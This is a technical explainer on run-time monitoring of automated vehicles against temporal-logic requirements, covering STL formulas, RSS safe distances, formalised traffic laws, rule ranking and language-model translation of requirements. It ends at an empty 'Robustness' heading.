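# Run-time monitoring of automated driving against formal requirements

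## What a run-time monitor does and why release testing is not enough

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a system's behaviour against a written requirement while the system operates. In an automated vehicle, the monitor reads a trace, which is a time-stamped sequence of values such as speed and distance to the car in front, and reports whether the requirement is satisfied, violated or undecided. Researchers usually write the requirements in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold and when. The technique comes from software engineering, where it is called runtime verification and has had its own workshop since 2001. Much of the recent work applies it to automated driving systems (ADSs), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task within stated conditions.

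An automated car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, when a van merges 35 metres ahead of it at the same speed. For illustration, the safe distance is what the car covers in two seconds, which is 60 metres at this speed, and the requirement gives the car five seconds to restore that distance. When the van merges, the statement "the gap is at least the safe distance" becomes false, but the requirement is not yet violated because the car still has its five seconds. If the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the gap widens while the safe distance shrinks with the falling speed. The gap reaches the safe distance after about 3.4 seconds, so the requirement is satisfied. At half that braking, this would take about 5.3 seconds. The gap would still be 2.5 metres too short at the five-second mark, and the verdict would be a violation.

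After two seconds, the verdict is undecided in both cases. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, defines "undecided" to mean that some continuations of the trace would satisfy the requirement and others would break it. A rule that must hold "at all times" therefore can't get a final verdict of "satisfied" while the car is still moving, because the car might break it in the next second.

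*Runtime Monitoring* (Nickovic, Brockmeyer and Teige, 2019) explains to engineers how to get from a sentence in the rulebook to a verdict. Someone first translates the informal requirement into a formal one, mostly by hand. A tool then turns the formal requirement into a monitor, which reads the trace and gives the verdict. The monitor needs no model of how the car works inside, but it does need every signal that the requirement mentions. Here that includes the gap to the van, which the car has to calculate from its sensor data.

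### Inside the automated driving system

Engineers traditionally divide an ADS into four parts. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go over the next few seconds. Planning computes a trajectory, which is a path and the speeds along it, and control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. A late recovery behind the van could start in any of the four. Perception may have detected the van late, prediction may have estimated that it would stay in its lane, planning may have set gentle braking, or the brakes may have delivered less than control commanded.

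The alternative is a single neural network that takes in raw sensor data and puts out steering commands. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the robotaxi company's system as falling between the two designs. Waymo merged many small modules into fewer, larger models because the collection had become unmaintainable, but it rejects the pure single network as a black box whose decisions are hard to understand. Waymo is arguing for its own architecture, but a single network is indeed harder to monitor. In a modular system, quantities such as "gap" and "speed of the van" pass from one part to the next, and a monitor can read them there. A single network contains only learned representations, which are long lists of numbers with no unit and no agreed meaning. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*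 (2026) calls this a "fundamental mismatch" with the notations in which people write requirements, and proposes a new logic to get round it. A monitor for a single-network car can still check the gap if it gets that number from another source.

Every ADS also has an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather, speeds and traffic for which its developers designed it. Test results apply only inside the ODD, and it can be hard to keep a car inside it because conditions change on roads that were within the ODD the day before. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that on 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California. Six days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. It also cited a car that had tried to get around Highway Patrol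 vehicles running a traffic break. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept serving surface streets. The company said there were no injuries or collisions. A crash count would not have included these events, but a monitor with the rule "do not enter a closed lane" could have detected them if the car recognised the closure.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic malfunctions, defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures". A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a sensor works to specification but the software misreads the scene. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate the hazardous scenarios they know of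 and to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. After release, they must keep monitoring the fleet, partly to find out whether their estimate of the residual risk at release was right.

### Proof, testing and monitoring

There are three ways to check that a car meets a requirement like the one about the gap, and they answer different questions.

Theorem proving and model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach, both produce proofs that cover all behaviours at once. These proofs concern a mathematical model of the car and are only as good as that model. One can prove that a planner never chooses a trajectory that closes the gap too far, given the true positions of everything around it, but not that the camera software will find every pedestrian, because nobody has a precise definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues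 (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, list this lack of a specification among the main obstacles to formal guarantees for learned perception. They add that camera images vary too much for anyone to validate the complete ODD.

Testing before release runs the real software or car through a selection of situations. One failure shows that there is a defect, but a long run of passes shows only that failures are probably rare in situations like the ones tested.

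Monitoring checks the single behaviour that actually occurs. It works in situations that no test engineer anticipated, and its verdicts apply to the actual vehicles rather than a model of them. According to Bartocci and colleagues, it gives precise information about the system's behaviour but covers only a limited part of its possible executions. A thousand satisfied verdicts do not establish what the car will do at the next merge, and Nickovic and colleagues warn that analysing individual traces cannot by itself give confidence that a system is correct. They recommend combining monitors with methods that generate test cases systematically. Mehmed's doctoral thesis, *Runtime Monitoring for Safe Automated Driving Systems* (2020), reports a consensus among experts that no single method is sufficient for an ADS, and presents monitoring as one of several complementary methods.

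### How far a car must drive to prove a point

The case for watching cars after release rests largely on a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that some harmful event happens at a constant average rate of r per kilometre, and that one event does not make another more likely. The probability of driving n kilometres without any event is then e^(−rn). If a test fleet has a clean record over a distance at which this probability is only 5%, one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, since a fleet with that rate or a worse one would have had at least a 95% chance of spoiling the record. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives

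n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r.

*Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in the first half of 2026. That is about 6.3 deaths per billion kilometres, so 3/r is roughly 473 million kilometres, or 294 million miles, without a death. In *Driving to Safety*, the 2016 RAND Corporation report that made this argument well known, Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Such a fleet would need more than 13 years to cover that distance.

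This distance would show only that the cars are no deadlier than the average for human traffic, which is the claim that needs the least driving. If one death occurs along the way, the required distance rises from 3/r to about 4.7/r, or some 750 million kilometres. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) starts from a somewhat higher human death rate, sets the target at half of it, adds a safety factor of two, and arrives at 844 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for their imaginary fleet.

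For more common harms, the required distance is much shorter. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rate Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers, 3/r is about four million miles, which a developer can manage. Road testing can thus answer the question for frequent events but not for rare and severe ones.

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same throughout, but the software in these cars changes all the time, and strictly speaking every release starts a new count. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company says this is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths, and the total combines miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting the total would reduce statistical power, and it justifies each new release with a separate safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence.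 Both points are fair, but they imply that mileage alone cannot show that the version now on the road is safe. The cars also drove these miles in public traffic after the decision to release, so the miles do not count as release testing.

Simulation can generate more merging vans in a night than a fleet meets in a year, but the results depend on whether simulated drivers and sensors behave like real ones. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways of reducing road testing for driver assistance and automated driving. They found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all of them, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

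The 3/r rule still holds for run-time monitoring, but monitoring lets us apply it to events that happen more often. If a car fails to restore its gap in time once every 1,000 km, a change in that rate becomes visible within thousands of kilometres instead of hundreds of millions. Showing whether fewer late recoveries also mean fewer deaths requires separate evidence.

### Recording, intervening, and where to look

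Some monitors only keep a record. *SENTIL* (2026) presents a tool for checking temporal-logic requirements and describes a trial of this kind on a real vehicle. For two hours, a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, checked 60 requirements, including lane keeping and minimum following distance, about 85 times a second, completing 612,000 rounds of checks. The trial is good evidence that such a computer can handle the computation, but two hours of driving is too short to show much about accidents. Waymo's "Critic", an AI system, has a similar role at a much larger scale. It reviews the fleet's driving, on the road and in simulation, and picks out undesirable behaviour for engineers to look at.

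Other monitors intervene. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) includes a case study of an adaptive cruise control with a faulty main controller, which is supposed to keep a set speed and a safe distance. The monitor compares speed and distance with a precomputed curve and issues its own commands before the gap becomes unsafe. Waymo describes an onboard validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop if one fails the check. Ferreira and colleagues regard simplicity as a key property of a safety monitor, since a simple program is easier to make reliable. Waymo's layer is AI-based, so it gives up some of that simplicity, and because the company's internal monitors are not public, outsiders cannot judge what benefit the added complexity brings.

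Whether a monitor records or intervenes matters most when it is wrong. A false alarm wastes an engineer's time if the monitor only records, but if it intervenes, the car may brake hard on a motorway with a lorry behind it. ISO 21448 treats unintended braking by an automatic emergency brake as a hazard, and its worked example accepts the system only if such braking is no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause.

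Monitors also differ in how much of the car they check. Mehmed's checks only the planner, by testing whether the proposed trajectory hits an obstacle or leaves the road. It can catch a bad plan, but not a collision with an obstacle missing from the obstacle list. Ferreira and colleagues point out that traditional safety monitors often assume the output of perception is correct. They cite a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street images that has no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, any label the network can give it is wrong, and only a monitor on perception itself could detect the error. The gap requirement applies to the whole vehicle, so checking it reveals a late recovery whichever part caused it, but doesn't identify that part.

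That repair is the other purpose of monitoring, and it proceeds in a cycle. Engineers write the requirement, and the monitor checks each merge against it. When the gentle braking leaves the car 2.5 metres short after five seconds, the system stores the trace and the surrounding sensor data. Engineers then look for the cause and find, say, that the planner limits braking for passenger comfort. They raise the limit, replay the merge, and recheck every other requirement, because harder braking may endanger the car behind. The monitor keeps running when the new version goes on the road, since the diagnosis may have been wrong or incomplete. Waymo's freeway trouble shows why this continued monitoring matters. Similar incidents in May 2026 had already led to a restriction and corrective changes, and the company gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. By November, Sataua reports, its cars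 were again driving into closed construction zones.

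## Writing driving rules as temporal-logic formulas

Before a monitor can check a rule such as "restore the gap in time", someone has to write the rule as a formula. Researchers who formalise driving rules mostly use three temporal logics, each extending the one before it.

### Three logics

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for verifying computer programs. It takes the ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies" and adds operators for time. If φ and ψ stand for any two formulas, then:

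- G φ ("globally", or always) means that φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ ("finally", or eventually) means that φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
- X φ ("next") means that φ holds at the next step.

LTL describes the order of events but not the time between them. The van requirement in LTL would be G(gap below safe distance → F gap at least safe distance), where the arrow means "implies". A car that restored its gap an hour later would satisfy it. *TR2MTL* (2024), which presents a language-model tool for formalising traffic rules, does not use LTL because LTL's operators have no durations. If the trace has a fixed number of samples per second, an LTL formula can count samples with nested "next" operators. At ten samples a second, however, a three-second limit takes up to thirty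 of these operators, and the formula becomes wrong if the sampling rate changes.

Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time interval to the operators. F_[0,3] φ means that φ holds at some moment between now and three seconds from now, and G_[0,3] φ means that it holds throughout those three seconds. The atomic propositions, the smallest statements in the formula, are still either true or false, and another program has to determine which.

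Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, puts measurements directly in the formula. Each atomic proposition μ is an inequality f(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) is the list of signal values at time t and f is any function that turns them into one number. These inequalities also make it possible to calculate by how much a trace meets or misses a requirement. In practice, STL and MTL are not strictly separated, and many authors write speeds and distances directly into formulas they call MTL.

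The complete grammar of STL fits on one line:

φ ::= ⊤ | μ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U_[a,b] φ₂

A formula is thus the constant "true" (⊤), an atomic proposition, the negation of a formula, two formulas joined by "and", or two formulas joined by "until" with a time interval. The true-or-false semantics fixes what each form means for a signal x at time t. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, define it as follows for sampled traces:

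- ⊤ always holds.
- μ holds if f(x(t)) ≥ 0.
- ¬φ holds if φ does not.
- φ₁ ∧ φ₂ holds if both parts do.
- φ₁ U_[a,b] φ₂ holds if there is a time t′ between t + a and t + b at which φ₂ holds, and φ₁ holds at every moment from t up to, but not including, t′.

The other operators are shorthand. F_[a,b] φ stands for ⊤ U_[a,b] φ, and G_[a,b] φ stands for ¬F_[a,b] ¬φ, since φ is always true in the interval exactly when it is never false there. The implication φ₁ → φ₂ stands for "not φ₁, or φ₂", so it holds whenever φ₁ is false.

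"Until" is easy to misuse. Suppose an engineer writes "stay behind the stop line until the light is green" as (behind the line) U_[0,120] (light is green). If a broken light stays red for three minutes, a car that waits correctly violates the formula, because "until" also requires the light to turn green within 120 seconds. A variant called weak until does not have this requirement.

### The van requirement as a formula

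The requirement about the merging van now becomes:

G( gap < safe distance → F_[0,3] gap ≥ safe distance )

The atomic proposition is "gap minus safe distance is at least zero", and the left side of the arrow is its negation. F_[0,3] gives the car three seconds from any moment when the gap is too short. G has no interval, so the rule applies throughout the trace.

With the time limit cut from five seconds to three, the car that braked at 2 metres per second squared now breaks the rule, because after three seconds it is still 4 metres short of a two-second gap. It would have to brake at about 2.4 metres per second squared to comply.

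The implication is redundant here. If the gap is long enough now, the requirement that it be long enough at some moment in the next three seconds is already met, so G F_[0,3](gap ≥ safe distance) means the same thing. Engineers keep the longer form because it reads like the original sentence and leaves room for further conditions to the left of the implication.

### Computing the safe distance

The two-second rule is easy to calculate but ignores how hard each vehicle can brake. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, derives the distance from a worst case. The vehicle in front, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the model allows for. The car behind, at speed v_r, takes a response time ρ before it brakes, and in the meantime it may still be accelerating at up to a_max. From then on it brakes at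 b_min or harder. The safe distance is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front vehicle's, or zero if that is negative:

d_safe = v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a_max = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 15.25 metres during its response time, reaches 31 metres per second, and needs another 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 79 metres.

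The safe distance depends heavily on b_min, which an engineer chooses. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the safe distance drops to 39 metres, and at 8 it is only 19 metres. The van's 35-metre gap is therefore far too short if b_min is 4 but ample if it is 8.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logical side of the theory, presents the theory's main attraction as a mathematical theorem that obeying the rules guarantees collision avoidance. The guarantee holds only under the theorem's premises, so it no longer applies if, for example, the road is icy and the car cannot reach the assumed braking rate b_min.

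The RSS distance can replace "safe distance" in the van formula. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) goes further and encodes the RSS rules themselves in STL to monitor a car in simulated tests. A situation counts as unsafe only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short, so a lorry alongside in the next lane is not a violation by itself. During the response time ρ, the car may accelerate only within its limit. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the RSS distance in formulas for the dangerous situations in ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based safety evaluation.

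The RSS rule prescribes how the car must respond, whereas the van formula requires a result within three seconds. A car that reacts exactly as RSS requires may still miss that deadline if the van brakes right after merging. RSS is better suited to deciding who was at fault, and the van formula to finding situations that stayed dangerous for too long.

### From a traffic law to a formula

RSS is an engineering proposal, and Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff point out in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022) that its rules have no legal basis. A monitor for legal compliance has to start from the law. That is harder because traffic rules rarely contain the detail an engineer would expect, as Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues observe in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*.

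Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), follow Rizaldi's group in splitting the formalisation of a traffic rule into two tasks. Codification gives the rule a logical structure with named placeholders, such as "if there is a vehicle ahead, keep a sufficient distance". Concretisation gives each placeholder a meaning that a program can compute. Lawyers and engineers can debate the two tasks separately, and a new court ruling on what is "sufficient" changes only the concretisation.

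Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, applied the whole process to the Chinese road traffic regulation. They found 25 articles on how to drive a motor vehicle and divided them into more than 90 clauses. Article 80, one of the easier articles, requires a car going faster than 100 km/h on an expressway to stay at least 100 metres behind the vehicle ahead in its lane. At lower speeds the car may shorten the distance "appropriately", but never to less than 50 metres.

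The work begins with finding out when the article applies. Yu and colleagues call this condition the trigger, and for Article 80 it is that the car is on the main carriageway and there is a vehicle in front. Next come the atomic propositions, which here compare the car's speed with 100 km/h and its gap with 100 or 50 metres. Put together, the rule is:

G( on main carriageway ∧ vehicle ahead → (speed > 100 ∧ gap > 100) ∨ (speed ≤ 100 ∧ gap > 50) )

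The formula leaves out the rule's word "appropriately", so a car at 99 km/h with a gap of 51 metres satisfies it even if a court would not find that gap appropriate.

A trigger can also depend on which manoeuvre is planned. Moving left may be a simple lane change or the start of overtaking, and different articles govern the two. The Chinese monitor therefore reads the planner's decision as well as the car's motion. Yu and colleagues tested it on recorded traffic that contained no planner decisions, so they inferred them. They assumed a lane change when a vehicle moved sideways faster than 0.25 metres per second, and overtaking if it was also less than 20 seconds from hitting a slower vehicle ahead.

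#### Putting numbers on vague words

Article 44 requires that a vehicle changing lanes "shall not affect" the vehicles driving normally in the other lane, but it gives no numbers. Yu and colleagues looked for thresholds in AD4CHE, a set of aerial recordings of Chinese highways. Most drivers who changed lanes had between 14 and 20 metres to the vehicle behind them in the new lane. Within that range, most of the following vehicles that slowed did so by less than 0.35 metres per second squared, which the researchers interpreted as prudence instead of obstruction. They set the minimum distance at 14 metres. They set the maximum time on the lane line at six seconds, which covers 99.92% of the recorded lane changes. They reasoned that the time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their speed, should exceed the duration of the lane change, and set this threshold at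 2.3 seconds.

This method replaces guesswork with evidence of what drivers do, but that may differ from what the law allows. AD4CHE also includes congested roads, where small gaps are normal. At 108 km/h, a car covers 14 metres in less than half a second. With these thresholds, the van that merged 35 metres ahead at equal speed met the distance conditions of Article 44, because the time to collision at equal speeds is infinite. The car behind it, which did nothing, was immediately 65 metres short of the distance Article 80 requires.

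German researchers have relied more on legal sources. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, drew on the German road traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. According to Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of the field, they worked with legal experts and gave the words "sufficient distance" a meaning with the help of court interpretations and formulas such as the German rule of thumb "half the speedometer reading in metres". The different definitions lead to quite different requirements for a car at 108 km/h behind a vehicle at the same speed:

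| Definition of the required gap | Metres |
|---|---|
| Half the speedometer reading | 54 |
| Two seconds of travel | 60 |
| RSS with the example values (b_min = 4) | 79 |
| Article 80 of the Chinese regulation | 100 |

One can also avoid choosing a single number. The *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describe a project with a carmaker, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems that formalised 111 German rules for highway driving. Because the rules contain vague terms, the project wrote two versions of each, one that reliably detects compliance and one that reliably detects violations. If, say, a gap of 54 metres were certainly sufficient and one of less than 27 metres certainly insufficient, the van's 35 metres would trigger neither. The monitor would then leave the case to a human, which is more honest than giving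 a verdict based on an arbitrary threshold. However, it would give no answer in exactly the cases that people dispute.

#### Exceptions and intersections

Esterle and colleagues put exceptions into the premise of a rule, to the left of the arrow. For a vehicle that cuts in, this could look as follows:

G( vehicle ahead ∧ ¬O_[0,3] cut-in → gap ≥ safe distance )

O_[0,3] ("once") means "at some moment in the last three seconds". After a cut-in, the car has the same three seconds as in the van formula. But the van formula allows any shortfall of up to three seconds, including one that the car caused by tailgating. This version allows only shortfalls that follow a cut-in, which is closer to what most people would consider fair. It also needs one more signal, because the monitor has to detect cut-ins.

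Manas and Paschke, whose work the survey describes, add exceptions in layers. The base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and a layer above it permits crossing cautiously to pass a stalled vehicle. Their system can record both that a car crossed the line and that the crossing had a valid reason.

Intersections are harder still because the rules depend on several road users at once. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff cover intersections with traffic lights, with signs and with neither, and define their predicates so that others can reuse them for other countries' laws. Yu and colleagues express "shall not interfere" geometrically. Their program computes the car's path through the intersection and finds where a path with priority crosses it. It then draws a virtual stop line for the car and a check area on the other path. The car must not cross the stop line while a vehicle with priority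 is in the check area.

### When rules conflict

Even perfectly formalised rules can contradict one another. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) describe a Waymo car that could not both stay in its lane and avoid a scooter rider who had fallen onto the road. It swerved into the lane to its left and nearly entered oncoming traffic. They contrast this with a Tesla that drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. A monitor that only lists violations would report a lane violation in both cases.

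Rules can conflict in too many combinations for engineers to write an exception for each one in advance. The most common alternative is to give each rule a weight and add up the weighted violations. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, object that suitable weights vary from one situation to another and are easy to misinterpret. Weighting also allows enough comfort to compensate for a small risk of collision, which may not be what anyone intended.

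They rank the rules instead. The planner then looks for the trajectory that least violates the first rule, using the second rule only to break ties, and so on down the list. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the car can pass it only by leaving the lane. Any trajectory that collides ranks last, whatever its other merits. The best trajectory passes the vehicle and then returns to the lane, and it ranks above one that makes slightly more progress but never returns.

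Optimizing ranked rules one at a time is slow. Halder and colleagues therefore assign each violation a grade and combine the grades into a single number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. Suppose there are three rules with grades from 0 to 3. A trajectory with grades 0, 1 and 3 gets 0 × 16 + 1 × 4 + 3 = 7, and one with grades 0, 2 and 0 gets 8. The planner chooses the first, however badly it does on the third rule. The method loses some precision because it treats violations of a rule with the same grade as equal.

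A strict ranking forces engineers to decide whether, for instance, clearance on the left matters more than clearance on the right. A rulebook, a structure that Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019, allows rules to be equal in rank or not comparable. But a planner may then have several trajectories and no way to choose among them.

ScenicRules applies rulebooks to the evaluation of driving software. Chang and colleagues collected 19 objectives, from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to limiting jerk, and wrote most of them in STL. Because 19 objectives can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, they sorted the objectives into seven groups and ranked the groups, with safety-critical rules first and passenger comfort last. A trajectory's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks, where a rule with m rules below it has weight 2^m. In a strict ranking of four rules, the weights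 are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule is worse than breaking the other three together.

They then checked whether people agree with this order, using a dataset in which volunteers had compared pairs of possible trajectories in 92 traffic situations. The rulebook ranked the majority's choice higher in 80.9% of cases. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, reached 82.3% after training on such judgements. The typical volunteer agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. Adjusting the order of the groups to each situation raised agreement to about 86%, but the algorithm fitted those orders to the same judgements, so part of the gain may be overfitting.

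In one of these disagreements, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The rulebook favoured swerving to gain clearance, while most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that future rules should distinguish violations that the car causes from those that others cause. RSS and the exception for cut-ins make a similar distinction.

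### Language models as translators

Writing formulas by hand is slow and takes training, so researchers have tried to automate it. Ye and colleagues built a benchmark of 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese, each with a correct STL formula, from six fields including automated driving. A typical task is to turn "within half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots" into F_[0,1800](altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89), in seconds, metres and metres per second. Their system, ReasonSTL, is a small language model with four billion parameters. It reasons in steps, uses ordinary programs to handle durations, units and arithmetic, and assembles the formula from the results.

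On an older and simpler benchmark, a version of the model without these tools got 81% of formulas exactly right, compared with 66% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. On the new benchmark, the full system scored 51% in English and 47% in Chinese, compared with 31% and 27% for DeepSeek-V4, the best general-purpose model.

Those figures count a formula as wrong even if it differs from the reference only in form. When people judged the meaning of 100 answers in each language, the difference between the models nearly vanished. ReasonSTL and Claude Opus 4.7 were each right in 53% of the English cases, and DeepSeek-V4 in 50%. The special training therefore mainly taught the small model to use the expected notation. That is still useful to a company that doesn't want to send confidential requirements to an outside provider. About half of all formulas in these tests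 had the wrong meaning, though general-purpose models released since then may do better.

The general-purpose models invented operators, converted units incorrectly and attached conditions to the wrong signal. ReasonSTL performed worst on events. "When the gap drops below 20 metres" can refer to the moment of crossing the threshold or to the whole time below it. A monitor using the first meaning warns once per event, while one using the second repeats the warning at every sample.

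The requirements in this benchmark already contain their numbers, but a traffic statute that demands a "sufficient" distance gives none, and no translator can find a number that isn't in the text. Manas and colleagues warn that language models may also make up rules or misread exceptions. They consider it safer to have legal experts write rules in a restricted form of English that an ordinary program always converts into MTL the same way. For now, a language model is useful for first drafts, provided that someone who can read the logic checks each draft.

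### Correct verdicts on the wrong formula

A monitor can evaluate a formula correctly even though the formula misstates the rule. The van formula has this problem. A car can satisfy it for an entire journey by repeatedly following too closely for 2.9 seconds, reaching the safe distance for an instant and closing up again. If the safe distance is two seconds of travel, a car also satisfies the formula when it runs into a braking van and comes to rest against its bumper within three seconds, because a stationary car needs a safe distance of zero and its gap is zero. A separate rule against collisions closes the second loophole. To close the first, the formula can require the restored gap to last, for example with F_[0,3] G_[0,5](gap ≥ safe distance), but then the car again violates the formula if a second van merges during those five seconds.

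Published formalisations have similar trouble. When Yu and colleagues ran their monitor on the highway recordings, it reported many violations of minimum speed and following distance because traffic was congested. One vehicle was travelling at 58 km/h in the innermost lane, where the minimum is 110 km/h. The formula matches the text of Article 78, but few people would say that every driver in a traffic jam is breaking the law. At intersections, the monitor required vehicles to stay within computed arcs with no tolerance, and again many failed.

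Small details in the wording of a formula also matter. Chang and colleagues changed their rule about the correct side of the road to require only the car's centre point, instead of its whole outline, to be on that side. This changed which trajectory the rulebook ranked higher in 69 comparisons, and which rule decided the outcome in 171. Overall agreement with human judgement fell only from 81% to 79%, so high overall agreement does not show that each formula is right.

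Involving lawyers helps, as in the German projects, but they have to be able to read the result. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people understand STL. Grundt, Köhne and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Runtime Monitoring of Complex System Requirements for Autonomous Driving Functions*, propose writing requirements as Traffic Sequence Charts, which are rows of small pictures of cars, lanes and distances with an exact logical meaning. They built a monitor for an example chart, which shows a car passing an obstacle and returning to its lane within 45 seconds, and tried it on simulated drives. They did not test whether lawyers find more mistakes in charts than in formulas, which would make the charts worthwhile.

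The objection is sound, and it limits what a verdict of "satisfied" can establish, but it is a weaker argument against writing formulas at all. A planner that keeps a "sufficient" distance also contains somebody's interpretation of that word, perhaps in a cost function or in millions of learned parameters, where lawyers are unlikely to see it. In a formula, anyone can see and criticise the 14 metres or the missing tolerance. Engineers can also test a formula before it goes into a car by running it on traces that legal experts have already judged. The test set should include traffic jams, cut-ins and cars that restore their gap only for an instant, since ordinary drives would reveal none of the faults described above.

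## Computing verdicts while the car is driving

A monitor in a moving car has only the part of the trace recorded so far, and it has to update its verdict with every new sample. For example, a car catches up with a slower van, and its monitor receives the margin once per second. The margin is the gap minus the safe distance, in metres. From second 0 to second 4 the margins are +5, +2, −1, −3 and −2. At second 5 the margin is +1 if the car has braked hard enough and −1 if it has not.

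The requirement is the van formula with the three-second limit. For every second of the drive, the margin must be at least zero either at that second or at some moment in the following three seconds. The gap first becomes too short at second 2, so the margin must be at least zero again by second 5.

### The third verdict

At second 4, "satisfied" would be wrong if the next margin is −1, and "violated" would be wrong if it is +1. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to monitor with only two verdicts. Under the weak view, a requirement is true as long as some continuation of the trace could satisfy it, and under the strong view, it is false as long as some continuation could violate it. A car that acted on the strong view would raise an alarm at almost every merge. A car that relied on the weak view could not distinguish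 a gap that has been restored from one that is still short with a second left to run. The verdict "undecided" applies when the two views disagree.

Bollig (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that no later sample can overturn the other two verdicts, "satisfied" and "violated", provided that the samples are right.

How soon a final verdict arrives depends on the operator. With "eventually", satisfaction can be confirmed early, but violation only at the deadline. The obligation from second 0 is satisfied at once because the margin is already +5, while the one from second 2 cannot fail before second 5. With "always", one bad sample is enough for a violation, but satisfaction can be confirmed only at the end of the interval. If the trip ends at second 4, the obligation from second 2 is never decided, and the engineers need a convention for counting such cases.

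### Requirements that no drive can settle

For some formulas, the verdict stays undecided however long the car drives. Bollig calls a formula monitorable if every finite trace has some finite continuation that leads to a final verdict. The classification below is his, and p and q stand for any atomic propositions.

| Formula | Can a finite trace satisfy it for good? | Can a finite trace violate it for good? | Monitorable |
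|---|---|---|---|
| G p | no | yes | yes |
| F p | yes | no | yes |
| F p ∨ G q | yes, once p holds | no | yes |
| G F p | no | no | no |
| F G p | no | no | no |
| X p ∨ G F p | only if p holds at the next step | no | no |

The LTL version of the van requirement, which has no time limit, belongs in the fourth row. As in the timed version, the implication is redundant, so the requirement reduces to G F(gap ≥ safe distance), which means the gap must be long enough infinitely often. After any finite drive, the requirement could still be either satisfied or violated. Adding the three-second limit makes the requirement stricter but also checkable, because every violation shows within three seconds.

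The last row shows why the definition of "monitorable" matters. If p holds at the next step, the verdict is "satisfied"; otherwise only G F p remains, and no verdict can ever follow. In the doctoral thesis *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*, Tian (2022) counts a formula as monitorable if the monitor can ever return anything other than "unknown", and this formula meets that weaker definition. Tian cites experiments by Bauer and colleagues in which 44% of the formulas were not monitorable. Engineers can find such formulas before the car drives, because a program can decide whether an LTL formula is monitorable, although long formulas may require a great deal of computation.

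### Robustness

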